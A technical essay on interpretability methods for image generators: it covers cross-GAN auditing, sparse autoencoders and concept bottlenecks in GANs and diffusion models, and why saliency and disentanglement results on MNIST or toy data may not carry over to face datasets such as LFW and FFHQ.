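Directions within a single generator can't show what it has failed to learn. *Cross-GAN Auditing* (Olson, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two generators, a reference and a client, and sorts attributes into those that both have, those that only the client has (novel) and those that only the reference has (missing). The method needs no attribute labels. Because the generators have separate latent spaces, the first number in one generator's code has no connection to the first number in the other's, so a comparison has to use the directions' effects on the images.

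Olson and colleagues used a generator trained on CelebA as a reference and compared it with others trained on cartoon faces, Disney characters and the artworks in MetFaces. They also compared two versions of StyleGAN3 trained on the same dataset, so any real differences between them must come from the architecture or the training run rather than the photographs.

CelebA-M is a version of CelebA without glasses, ties or smiles. It serves as a control because an audit of a generator trained on it should list those three attributes as missing. Most tests of latent directions lack such a control, because nobody knows in advance which attributes a generator has learned. But a complete absence of smiles is easier to detect than a shortage of smiles among one group of people, and such a shortage is closer to the biases in real collections of faces.

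## Sparse features and concept layers in image generators

A direction for age or smiling usually involves many of a generator's units. One unit can also contribute to several unrelated directions, so any single label for it will be wrong for some images. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) gives an example from a convolutional network for cell images, where the same feature maps were active on both mitochondria and lysosomes.

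### Three properties in two units

One proposed cause is superposition. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the hypothesis that a layer with $n$ units encodes far more than $n$ concepts, each as a fixed direction. These directions can't all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere with each other, but only slightly if few of them are active on any one input.

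Suppose a layer has two units and represents eyeglasses as the direction (1, 0), hats as (0, 1) and beards as (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to eyeglasses and beards, and the second to hats and beards. Naming either unit after a single property would therefore be wrong, even though each property has its own direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to recover such directions without labels. Its encoder turns the layer's values $h$ into a longer list $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $f_i$, called features:

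$$\hat h=\sum_i z_i f_i,\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The set of directions is called the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero.

If a face has the values $h=(3,\,4)$, the dictionary can rebuild them exactly as 5 × beard, or as 3 × eyeglasses plus 4 × hat. With $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is 0.5 for the beard and 0.7 for the eyeglasses and hat, so training favours the beard. But a clean-shaven person with glasses and a hat could produce the same two values, and the autoencoder would then wrongly encode a beard. The method relies on such combinations being rare.

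The penalty also shrinks the features. Lowering the beard feature from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Many newer autoencoders therefore use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. *TIDE* (2025) explains that this fixes the number of active features directly and makes the penalty unnecessary. If the encoder in this example multiplies $h$ by each direction, the results are 3, 4 and 5, and TopK with $k=1$ keeps the beard feature at 5.

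### Curve detectors and a deepfake detector

The classifier InceptionV1 has a family of units that respond to curves at different angles, with some angles missing. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found curve detectors that filled in gaps. The autoencoders also split some units that had responded to unrelated things into features with clearer meanings. The curve result is fairly strong evidence because the missing angles were known in advance, whereas people usually invent a feature's label after seeing its pictures.

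A large dictionary may contain many features that are never active. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, cites an autoencoder with 34 million features, only 12 million of which were ever active. Partly to reduce the number of inactive features, Bozoukov used TopK-style autoencoders with shared encoder and decoder weights on InceptionV1's later layers.

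The same approach could be applied to a GAN's discriminator. The closest example is *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), which applied an autoencoder to a network that separates real from fake images. In every layer, far fewer features were active than the layer had units, which the paper interprets as redundancy in the detector. But features that became inactive while the autoencoder was being trained would also lower the count, so the count alone doesn't show how much the detector represents.

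### SDXL Turbo

Research on sparse autoencoders for image generators has concentrated on diffusion models, and no sparse autoencoder trained on a GAN's hidden layers appears to have been published. *Sparse Generative Adversarial Network* (2019) built a generator that outputs a few coefficients for each image patch and multiplies them by a fixed dictionary, but this makes the output sparse by design. *StyleAutoEncoder for manipulating image attributes using pre-trained StyleGAN* (2024) attached an autoencoder to StyleGAN's transformed latent code $w$. The autoencoder reserves one number for each labelled attribute, and its loss has no sparsity penalty.

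The experiment seems technically feasible. A 32-by-32 layer gives 1,024 lists of unit values per face, so 10,000 generated faces would supply over ten million training examples.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a general-purpose text-to-image diffusion model that can generate an image in one step. Like many diffusion models, it uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks a grid of values and then expands it. They chose four of the eleven blocks that combine the image with the text prompt, and trained on the change each block makes at each position in the grid. With 1.5 million prompts and 16 by 16 positions, that gave 384 million examples per block. The main autoencoders had 5,120 features, four times the number of values at each position, and the best version kept 160 active.

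In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025), a vision-language model named each feature by summarising what the images that activated it had in common. Each name was based on only a few dozen images.

Surkov and colleagues then tested whether features could carry a visible property from one image to another. They generated two images from the same noise with nearly identical prompts, for example one for a pig and one for a bunny, and used a segmentation network to outline each animal. They scored each feature by its share of the total activation within the pig's outline minus its share within the bunny's. A feature with 20% of the total for the pig and 5% for the bunny scores 0.15. When they added the top-scoring features to the bunny's generation and subtracted some of the bunny's own, the resulting image mixed both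 animals.

The comparison covered nine kinds of edit. For the same amount of change to the original image, sparse features brought the result closer to the new prompt than single neurons or copying the whole difference in activations did. The exception was deleting an object. In the paper's example of that failure, the object moved elsewhere.

The team prepared 50 examples of each edit and kept the 20 to 47 in which the properties were visible and the outlines correct, so these results come from cases that suited the test. The experiment also moved features in groups, so it shows that the dictionary is useful for editing, but not that each feature's name correctly predicts its effect.

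One late block mattered most for colour, material, background and style, and another for adding or changing objects. An earlier block seemed to control composition when the team edited images by hand, but the benchmark rarely selected its features. That may be because both images started from the same noise and already had similar layouts.

### Features that change between steps

A GAN generator has one set of hidden values per image, while a diffusion model has a new set at every denoising step. A feature in a diffusion model may therefore be active for different reasons, or have different effects, at early and late steps.

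Tinaz and colleagues studied this in Stable Diffusion v1.4, another model for general images. They trained 18 autoencoders, one for each combination of U-Net block (three were used) and step (first, middle or last), with and without the text prompt. The dictionaries held thousands of features. To label them, the researchers generated images from 40,000 prompts and ran object detection and segmentation. They gave a feature an object's name if the IoU between the feature's region and the object's was above 0.5, ten times the cut-off in *GAN Dissection*.

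At the first step, when the model's output still showed nothing recognisable, the features predicted roughly where objects would appear. In the middle block, the average IoU between the predicted and real regions was about 0.26, which means that about 41% of each region would overlap the other if the two were equal in size.

The team then changed features in that block to move a bee, a book or a dog into a chosen quarter of the picture, or to give the whole picture a style such as a cartoon look:

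| Stage | Attempt to move an object | Attempt to change the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | works, with strong changes | alters the composition, not the style |
| Middle | fails and causes distortions | works, with the layout preserved |
| Final | minor changes in detail | minor changes in texture |

In one middle-stage attempt, a teacup turned into a book while the large book stayed where it was. The book feature still affected what was drawn in that area, but it no longer determined the layout.

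The style results are harder to interpret. Tinaz and colleagues chose the cartoon feature at the middle step, then used label similarity to pick its counterparts at the other steps. The early intervention may have failed because style isn't settled at that stage, or because the matched feature had little to do with cartoons. Skip connections also carry information around the edited block, which the team gives as a likely reason early edits had to be so strong.

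Using one dictionary for every step avoids the matching problem. Surkov and colleagues trained theirs only on SDXL Turbo's one-step process, but it also reconstructed activations well in the four-step process and in the 20-step SDXL model. The active features were very similar from each step to the next, but small changes could still add up. If the cosine similarity between neighbouring steps were 0.95, the vector of feature values would turn by about 18 degrees at each step, and five turns in the same direction would reduce the similarity to about zero.

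A single dictionary can also wrongly decode an ordinary shift in a layer's values as a visible property. In the two-unit example, suppose the first unit's values are all 2 higher at late steps. A face with no glasses, hat or beard then has the values (2, 0), which the dictionary decodes as eyeglasses with strength 2.

*DifFRACT* (2026) handles such shifts in FLUX.1, a newer model for general images, by rescaling and offsetting the encoder's input according to the step. It uses transcoders, which predict a sub-network's output from its input, whereas autoencoders reconstruct their input. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one autoencoder across all steps and U-Net blocks so that researchers can compare the same feature throughout. Both methods make features easier to compare, but adding a feature early may still have a different visible effect from adding it late.

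### Smiles and noses in face diffusion models

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to diffusion models trained on FFHQ and on the high-resolution version of CelebA. The autoencoder reads the lowest-resolution layer of the U-Net at 50 steps from the noisier half of the diffusion process, and has many more features than the layer has units. The paper argues that naming a feature after the images that activate it most is unreliable for faces, because a smile also changes the cheeks, eyes and face shape.

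They instead labelled the features with supervision. For each concept, they used 1,000 real images to train a linear map from the feature values to a change in the layer. CLIP guided the training by measuring whether the edited image matched a description such as "smiling". They then kept the features with the largest weights in the map and scaled them to edit new faces.

The paper rates edits by dividing the average change in the target attribute by the average change in the others. If an edit changes the smile score by 4 and the other scores by 1 on average, the ratio is 4.

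| Edit | CASL | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 |

Only the smile edit has a clear lead, and even its spread was large, at ±2.3 for CASL. For noses, the target score changed barely more than the average unrelated attribute did. The ratio also does not measure the direction of a change, so making half the faces smile and the other half frown would count as a strong smile edit.

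A more basic problem is that the edits do not use the autoencoder's own decoder directions, so they do not prove that the sparse features mean "smile". They use the directions of a linear map trained specifically to produce the concept. A similar map trained on randomly chosen features, or on the layer's original units, might also produce smiles. Adding the decoder direction of a single feature would be a more direct test.

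*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports sparse features for facial attributes, but its autoencoder works on the text embeddings that go into SDXL. The features therefore describe how the model encodes a prompt for a face rather than how its image layers generate one.

### A bottleneck with named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which particular numbers stand for concepts that people choose in advance, such as "smiling" or "wearing lipstick". The network must pass its information through this layer, so a user can read or change the numbers. Earlier bottleneck generators had to be trained from scratch on labelled images.

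Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, added the layer to finished generators. They split a generator into two frozen parts and trained an autoencoder to sit between them. For faces, its middle layer has two numbers for each of eight yes-or-no concepts, plus 40 unnamed numbers for everything else, or 56 in all. Training has three goals:

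1. The rebuilt values should produce nearly the same image as the original ones.
2. The concept numbers should match the labels that a separate classifier gives the image.
3. Swapping a concept's two numbers should produce an image that the classifier labels accordingly.

If a face has values of 2.1 for "smiling" and −0.7 for "not smiling", the user swaps the two values, and the decoder and the rest of the generator produce the new face. Alternatively, an optimiser can search for a small change to the original hidden values that makes the encoder predict a smile. That search doesn't use the decoder, so the team also trained a version without one, called a concept controller. It leaves the generator's own path unchanged, so it is no longer a bottleneck.

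The table gives the results for a StyleGAN2 trained on the high-resolution version of CelebA. Steering success is the share of faces originally without a target concept in which a third network recognised that concept after the edit. The original generator had an FID of 7.66 (lower is better).

| Method | Concept accuracy | Steering success | FID after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, swapped numbers | 86.0% | 40.3% | 9.65 |
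| Bottleneck, optimised edit | 86.0% | 61.7% | 7.67 |
| Concept controller, optimised edit | 83.6% | 68.0% | 7.65 |

Changing an accurate concept number doesn't always change the face as intended. Human raters agreed with 94% of the bottleneck's male-or-female predictions, but when the team swapped the numbers to make a face female, raters recognised only 18% of the results as female. The same kind of edit for smiles succeeded 77% of the time. One possible reason is that other numbers, including those for lipstick and heavy makeup, were still set for a male face. The 40 unnamed numbers could also carry information about gender, since training discourages this only indirectly.

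The results depend heavily on the classifier that supplies the labels. When CLIP supplied them using only the concepts' names, accuracy fell to 67.3% and the success rate of steering by swapped numbers fell to 20.6%. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of steering success does not account for side effects, so an edit that adds the intended smile counts as a success even if it also changes the hair colour.

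On a diffusion model trained on the same faces, swapping the numbers worked only 23.5% of the time, although the concept accuracy was 89.8%. The team used the bottleneck only in the last 400 of 1,000 noise levels because its predictions were unreliable on noisier images. If layout forms as early in faces as it does in general images in Stable Diffusion, much of it is already fixed by then, which could explain part of the difference. Optimised edits raised the success rate to 50.5%.

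### Finding concepts and imposing them

Only some of these results are about faces:

| Study | Images | Where it reads the generator | Size | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | general | four U-Net blocks | 5,120 features per block | vision-language model, afterwards |
| Tinaz and colleagues | general | three U-Net blocks | thousands of features | segmentation, afterwards |
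| He and colleagues | faces, also churches and animals | lowest-resolution U-Net layer | many more features than units | CLIP and 1,000 images per concept |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | faces, also birds | between two parts of a GAN or diffusion model | 8 face concepts and 40 unnamed numbers | classifier, during training |

A sparse autoencoder can find something nobody thought to look for, such as a missing curve detector. A bottleneck has no named concept for a defect or a microphone unless someone adds one, but its concepts have the same names in every generator, which makes generators easier to compare. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that sparse autoencoders only postpone the labelling, and that people have to interpret the features again for each new dictionary.

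Some methods combine sparse features with concept layers. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) fixed the concepts in advance but learned sparse codes for them. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general image generator, their method reproduced images with combinations of concepts that were absent from the training data.

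Sparse autoencoders also impose a preference for few active features. Suppose a face generator stores smiles as (1, 0) and visible teeth as (0, 1). The penalty for a toothy smile, (1, 1), is 2 if it is represented by two features, but only 1.41 if it is represented by a single feature along (0.71, 0.71). If smiles and teeth usually appear together, the dictionary may contain a "toothy smile" feature even though the generator stores the two separately. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces several such patterns to the assumptions of dictionary learning, and argues that researchers need ways to separate them from what the network contains.

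One such check is a comparison with a network that has random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for sparse features were similar in trained and random language models. For faces, researchers could train a second dictionary on an untrained copy of the generator and label its features in the same way. If those features scored equally well, the original dictionary's scores would be poor evidence of what the generator had learned.

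## Why clean results on simple data may not hold for faces

Researchers often try a visualisation method on handwritten digits first, because the images are small and the networks train quickly. If the pictures come out clean, they may expect the method to work on a face GAN as well. That expectation rests on three premises:

1. The method gave clean pictures on simple data.
2. The method, and not the data, made the pictures clean.
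3. Face photographs preserve whatever made the method work.

Anyone can check the first premise by looking at the pictures. The other two are harder to check, and each fails for at least some methods.

### The black background

Gradient × input gives pixel $i$ the credit $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$. In an unnormalised MNIST image, black is 0, so every background pixel gets zero credit. The heatmap can only be bright on the strokes, whatever the network has learned.

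A 3-by-3 picture of the digit 1 is enough to see this. Here $g$ holds the derivatives of the score for "1", and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids cell by cell:

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad g=\begin{pmatrix}-0.7&0.5&-0.6\\-0.4&0.6&-0.5\\-0.8&0.5&-0.7\end{pmatrix},\quad x\odot g=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5&0\\0&0.6&0\\0&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The derivatives indicate that white pixels on either side of the stroke would lower the score. Multiplying by the pixel values removes that information and leaves a clean vertical line. Even if the derivatives in the middle column were random, such as −0.3, 0.4 and −0.6, a plot of the product's absolute values would still show a vertical line. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies by the same pixel values, so it has the same problem.

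Adebayo and colleagues observed the effect in networks that had memorised shuffled labels. The maps of a handwritten 0 changed sign in places but kept the digit's shape. The effect was clearest on MNIST because its background pixels are zero. They warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, describes the input in this product as a filter that doesn't depend on the model and may reduce noise.

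One reason to multiply the gradient by the input is that in a linear score, $y=\sum_i w_ix_i$, the product $w_ix_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ contributes to the total, as *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out. A black pixel contributes nothing to this total, so gradient × input gives it no credit, but the label can still depend on it. For example, closing the gap at the top of a handwritten 4, which consists entirely of black pixels, can turn it into a 9.

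The clean map also depends on the range of the pixel values. Suppose the same network receives pixels between −1 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, with its first layer adjusted so that every image gets the same score as before. All the derivatives halve. A stroke pixel whose derivative was 0.5 now gets 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 credit, while a background pixel whose derivative was −0.7 goes from zero credit to −1 × −0.35 = 0.35. The background pixel is now brighter than the stroke pixel, even though the network's scores haven't changed. The second premise is therefore false for gradient × input on unnormalised MNIST.

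### Sunglasses, black squares and grey owls

Face photographs have no uniform black background for multiplication by the input to remove, and their dark areas often matter. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (Brocki and Chung, 2020) compares Rectified Gradients, which discards small values during the backward pass and multiplies the result by the input, with a version that leaves out the multiplication.

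The face experiment used a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on CelebA. A VAE compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Unlike a GAN's generator, it takes an image as input, so an ordinary heatmap can be drawn over that image. The heatmap explained a score, which was the similarity between a photograph's code and a concept vector for eyeglasses. For people in sunglasses, Rectified Gradients highlighted the area around the dark lenses but left the lenses blank. When the heatmap was not multiplied by the input image, the lenses were highlighted.

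That comparison doesn't show which map is right, since the score could depend partly on the skin around the lenses. Another experiment by Brocki and Chung has a known answer. They put black squares on 2,000 randomly chosen photographs out of 4,000 and trained a small classifier to detect the squares. The classifier reached 99.8% accuracy on test images, but Rectified Gradients gave every pixel inside the squares a score of exactly zero.

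Gradient × input assigns no importance to pixels stored as 0, and rescaling the pixel values only changes which colour this affects. For an ImageNet classifier with pixels between −0.5 and 0.5, the method suppressed mid-grey and did badly on great grey owls. A discriminator might recognise some original LFW images by their black borders, but gradient × input could never show this when black is stored as 0.

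The sign of a gradient is also harder to interpret in photographs. Smilkov and colleagues note that MNIST digits are always white, so a positive derivative counts as evidence for the label. In a photograph the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. They got clearer ImageNet maps by taking the absolute value of the gradient. A smile shows bright teeth but can darken the creases beside the mouth, so a face researcher has the same reason to drop the signs. However, dropping them removes most of the difference between a trained network's gradient × input map and a random network's.

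### Separate classes and continuous variation

Digits fall into ten classes with little in between, while age, pose and expression vary continuously. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, tried one method on both kinds of image. InfoGAN gives the generator some additional code numbers $c$ beside the random noise $z$, and trains it to make those numbers recoverable from the image. A network $Q$ estimates $c$ from the generated image $x$, and the training raises

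$$L=\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid x)]+H(c)$$

where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about $c$ before seeing the image. For ten equally likely categories, $H(c)=\ln 10\approx2.30$. If $Q$ always gives the correct category a probability of 0.9, then $L$ is 2.30 − 0.11 = 2.19 (or 2.20 before rounding), and if $Q$ is always certain and correct, $L$ reaches the maximum of 2.30.

On MNIST, $L$ quickly reached about 2.30, whereas images from an ordinary GAN with the same additional network carried little information about the code. The categories mostly corresponded to digits, and after each was matched to a digit, using the code to classify real digits gave an error of 5%. Two continuous code numbers controlled rotation and width. A high $L$ doesn't guarantee that the categories mean anything to people, because a generator that used them for ten stroke thicknesses could score just as well.

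The evidence for faces is weaker. On computer-rendered 3D faces, Chen and colleagues found code numbers that controlled horizontal rotation, vertical angle, lighting and face width. For each property, they showed whichever of five runs looked most like earlier supervised results, and they used different training settings for rotation, vertical angle and lighting. The pictures therefore don't show that a single generator could control all four properties separately.

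On CelebA, InfoGAN used ten code variables with ten categories each, and showed pictures for four of them, which changed pose, glasses, hair and emotion. It reported no figure comparable to the 5% error on digits. Pose, which is continuous, came out in steps. If ten categories covered a range of 90 degrees evenly, each would span 9 degrees, but the number of steps would come from the researchers' choice of code, not from the faces. Ten categories was an informed choice for MNIST because there are ten digits, but nobody knows the right number for hairstyles.

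### Independent and correlated factors

More generally, the images alone can't determine which code numbers are the right ones, as *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved. This is a problem for any method that looks for meaningful code numbers without labels.

Suppose a generator draws faces from two independent Gaussian numbers, with $z_1$ controlling the smile and $z_2$ the glasses. Now define

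$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These are also independent Gaussian numbers. A second generator could take $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, undo the mixing in its first layer, and produce exactly the same range of faces. But raising $\hat z_1$ by 1 raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by 0.71, so it changes the smile and the glasses together. Training on the faces alone provides no basis for choosing the first generator over the second. The theorem extends this to any distribution in which the code numbers are independent, including distributions that a simple rotation would change.

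Locatello and colleagues don't rule out success at the task in practice. A network's architecture, its training and the structure of the data may all favour the separated version. But success depends on such a preference, and one that suits digits or rendered shapes may not suit faces.

Real faces add a second obstacle because their attributes are correlated. The more closely a generator matches real photographs, the less it can control each attribute with a separate, independent code number. For example, a set of photographs might contain 40% older people with glasses, 40% younger people without, and 10% each of the other two combinations. If $z_1$ alone controlled glasses, $z_2$ alone controlled age, and the two were independent, each combination would make up 25% of the output. To reproduce the 40%, the generator must let at least one attribute depend on both numbers.

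Synthetic datasets avoid this conflict when their makers vary every factor independently. StyleGAN can also avoid it, because the entries of its transformed code $w$ don't have to be independent. This may partly explain why *StyleSpace Analysis* measured better disentanglement in $w$ than in $z$.

Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 models on seven datasets, using six kinds of VAE, six regularisation strengths per kind and 50 random seeds per strength. The datasets contained simple shapes, cars and toys, with known factors such as position and size. On average, the kind of VAE explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding the regularisation strength brought this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A model with poor settings could score higher than one with good settings because of its random seed.

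They then tested whether good settings carry over from one dataset to another. They picked the best-scoring settings for one seed, trained with those settings again under a different seed, and checked how often the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Settings that gave no advantage would score about 50%, or slightly more because ties count as successes. Most of the advantage disappeared on a different dataset, although all seven datasets were toy ones and three were variants of a fourth. The choice of metric matters too, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the metrics don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

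None of these models was a GAN, and none of the images was a face photograph. The experiment also concerned how to train a network with readable codes, which is a different task from interpreting an existing network. Still, the experiment makes the third premise harder to accept without a test. If a training setup that works on one set of shapes often fails on another, a clean result on shapes gives little reason to expect one on faces.

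### Plain and cluttered backgrounds

A plain background helps some heatmap methods and harms others. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}(x+\epsilon_j)$$

Here $\epsilon_j$ is the noise in copy $j$. Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with other methods on 200 photographs and found that it improved the maps most when the object stood against a uniform background. Guided backpropagation drew the sharpest maps on some photographs but was prone to failure, especially against uniform backgrounds. They could not explain the difference. A researcher who tested the methods on digits might therefore choose a different one than if they had tested them on street photographs, even with the same kind of network.

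Heatmaps of images with cluttered backgrounds also need to be read differently for a classifier and a discriminator. A classifier that names people can mostly ignore everything outside the face, so a bright patch in the background of its heatmap is a warning sign. The same patch could be correct for a discriminator, which has to judge the whole picture, because a badly drawn microphone behind the person is valid evidence that the image is fake.

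### Known and unknown right answers

Brocki and Chung had placed the black squares themselves, so they could tell that their first heatmaps were wrong. Locatello and colleagues could score their models because they knew the position and size of every shape. Portraits come with no such record of what a network should use.

Smilkov and colleagues faced this problem with ImageNet and used two visual criteria instead. They asked whether the highlights stayed on the object, and whether maps for two labels in the same image marked different objects. Neither criterion works well for a face discriminator. The first favours maps that highlight eyes and mouths, so if the discriminator actually relied on the border between hair and background, a correct map would look worse than a wrong one. The second does not apply because the discriminator has no second label to compare.

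A map can pass the visual test even when the derivatives are random, as the 3-by-3 example shows. The test seems safer on digits because a person knows which strokes make a 7, but knowing this doesn't tell them what the network does.

### Varied pixels and varied structure

When people call face photographs more complex than digits, they may mean that the pixels vary more (in colour, lighting, skin texture and individual hairs) or that the structure varies more (in which objects appear, how many there are and where they are). Photographs of television static have very varied pixels but no structure, while line drawings of rooms may have simple pixels and very varied structure.

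Aligned FFHQ portraits vary widely in their pixels but little in their structure, whereas in a bedroom the bed can be in any corner and a lamp may be missing. ScienceBlog's *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots* notes that GANs have become remarkably good at faces but produce odd results on wider scenes.

Directions in face generators may be so readable because the images vary little in layout. Suppose a smile brightens one pixel by 1. If the mouth is always at the same pixel, the average difference between smiling and unsmiling faces is 1 at that pixel, and adding that same change to any face produces a smile. If the mouth is equally likely to be at any of five pixels, the average difference is 0.2 at each of them, which produces a faint smear instead of a smile. A generator can handle this by storing position and expression separately, but it then has more to learn and is harder for a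 researcher to interpret.

Faces can be harder than digits for a heatmap multiplied by the input, because their pixels vary more. Varied structure is a bigger problem than varied pixels for a latent direction, and aligning the faces removes much of that variation, so faces can be easier than bedrooms for this method. But alignment also makes it harder to tell a unit for eyes from a unit for a place in the frame, so an easily readable result may be less faithful than it looks.

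How complex LFW is depends on how a researcher prepares it. The original photographs are not aligned, so their structure varies more than FFHQ's, though their resolution is much lower. Aligning the faces and cropping them tightly removes most of that variety, and reducing the images to 32 by 32 pixels also removes much of the fine detail.

| Images | Values per image | Images in the set per value | Structure |
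|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 89 | one digit, centred |
| LFW, cropped to 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 4.3 | one face, little background |
| LFW, original | 187,500 | 0.07 | centred face, varied surroundings |
| FFHQ | 3,145,728 | 0.02 | one face, aligned |

The third column is a poor guide to difficulty. FFHQ has the fewest images for each value, yet StyleGAN learned to draw convincing portraits from it. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so counting every value exaggerates how much there is to learn. The number of examples for each kind of variation seems to matter more, and LFW has few examples of many kinds.

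### GANs trained on LFW

In *Conditional generative adversarial nets for convolutional face generation*, Gauthier trained an ordinary GAN and a conditional one, which also receives a list of facial attributes. He thought the backgrounds in LFW photos ranged from distracting to severely harmful for learning faces, and used a version cropped to the face at 32 by 32 pixels. He kept the 36 of 73 attributes that had a clear visible effect in the crops.

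The ordinary GAN mostly generated faces of white men. Gauthier attributed this to the imbalance in the training photographs and to a generator with too few units, and suggested that a larger one might help. But a larger generator also has more capacity to memorise the 13,233 photographs, and he thought the shallow design, with a single transposed convolution, helped prevent overfitting.

In the conditional GAN, raising the "senior" number made many faces visibly older, and raising "mouth open" opened their mouths or made them smile. Many of the other attributes had no such clear effect. Gauthier suspected that some weren't clearly visible and that others were too strongly correlated with the rest. Each number was labelled with the attribute it represented, but correlation could still have prevented the generator from using the numbers separately.

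A small dataset can cause overfitting in several places. The attributes are confidence values, and a list of 36 probably identifies nearly every photograph uniquely. Gauthier worried that a generator given these exact lists could learn to reproduce the matching photographs, so during training he drew new lists from a smoothed version of the data. He also showed some generated faces beside their nearest training photographs, and the two differed in each case. This makes direct copying unlikely for those faces, though a nearest-neighbour search on pixels can miss a copy that has shifted or changed in brightness.

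The discriminator can memorise photographs even if the generator doesn't. On held-out photographs, the loss of Gauthier's discriminator moved towards 0.69, its value when every score is one half. This could mean that the generator had become very good, or that the discriminator recognised its training photographs and could only guess about new ones. A much lower loss on the training photographs would indicate memorisation.

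Holding out photographs at random, as Gauthier did, isn't a strict enough test on LFW because the same person can easily appear on both sides of the split. A network that has memorised that person's face would then seem to generalise. The 1,680 people with more than one picture account for 9,164 of the images, or 69%.

*Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) compared three conditional models on LFW faces at 64 by 64 pixels. The dataset was enlarged with altered copies of its images, which help against overfitting to exact pixels but add no new people. Each model generated faces from lists of attributes, and a second network estimated the attributes of those faces. The plain GAN had an error of 27.89 ± 3.07, a VAE 27.59 ± 1.42, and a combination of the two 22.39 ± 1.16. The paper calls the GAN's performance surprisingly poor and gives unstable training as the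 suspected cause. The GAN's spread was more than twice that of either other model, so a visualisation of a single LFW GAN may describe an unusually poor training run.

A hobby project, *GAN_LFW* by alex-rbch, reports more favourable results. It trained a GAN on centred faces of 36 by 36 pixels, and its page describes varied expressions, facial hair and occasional glasses or hats, with examples but no counts. The page also describes runs that collapsed, in which the discriminator began scoring generated faces above real ones even as the generated faces got worse. In such a run, a heatmap of the evidence for "real" would mostly mark features of the generated faces.

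### What a generator leaves out

According to the same project page, a GAN should produce varied images because the discriminator would lower its scores for any type of face the generator kept drawing, pushing the generator towards others. This pressure isn't always enough. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that scene generators leave out whole classes of objects.

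"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" runs a segmentation network over 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs, and compares the average area of each object class. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. The paper summarises the differences by applying the FID formula to pixel counts per class instead of a classifier's features. For bedrooms, an older WGAN-GP model scored 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6 (lower is better). Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's gap was larger than sampling error.

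The generators left these objects out of the scene rather than drawing them blurred or distorted. Rarity can't fully explain this, because the church generator left out people even though they appear in the photographs more often than some classes it did draw, such as fountains.

Visualising a generator's units cannot reveal that the generator leaves out something in its training data. Suppose 5% of the training faces wear hats and the generator never draws one. Dissection of 10,000 generated faces would find no hat regions and therefore no hat units, and the result would be the same for a generator trained on photographs without any hats. Ablation and latent directions have the same limit. Dissection of a classifier, however, uses real photographs, including some with hats, so the absence of a hat unit is evidence about the network.

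To show omissions in single images, Bau and colleagues took a real photograph and searched for the closest picture the generator could make. Earlier methods searched for a latent code. They worked on a five-layer DCGAN but recovered neither the code nor the image accurately on a 15-layer Progressive GAN, another case in which success on a small network didn't carry over. The team instead searched for the values of a hidden layer:

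1. A trained encoder makes a first guess at the latent code.
2. The generator's early layers turn that guess into hidden values.
3. An optimiser adjusts the hidden values until the later layers reproduce the photograph as closely as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the first guess.

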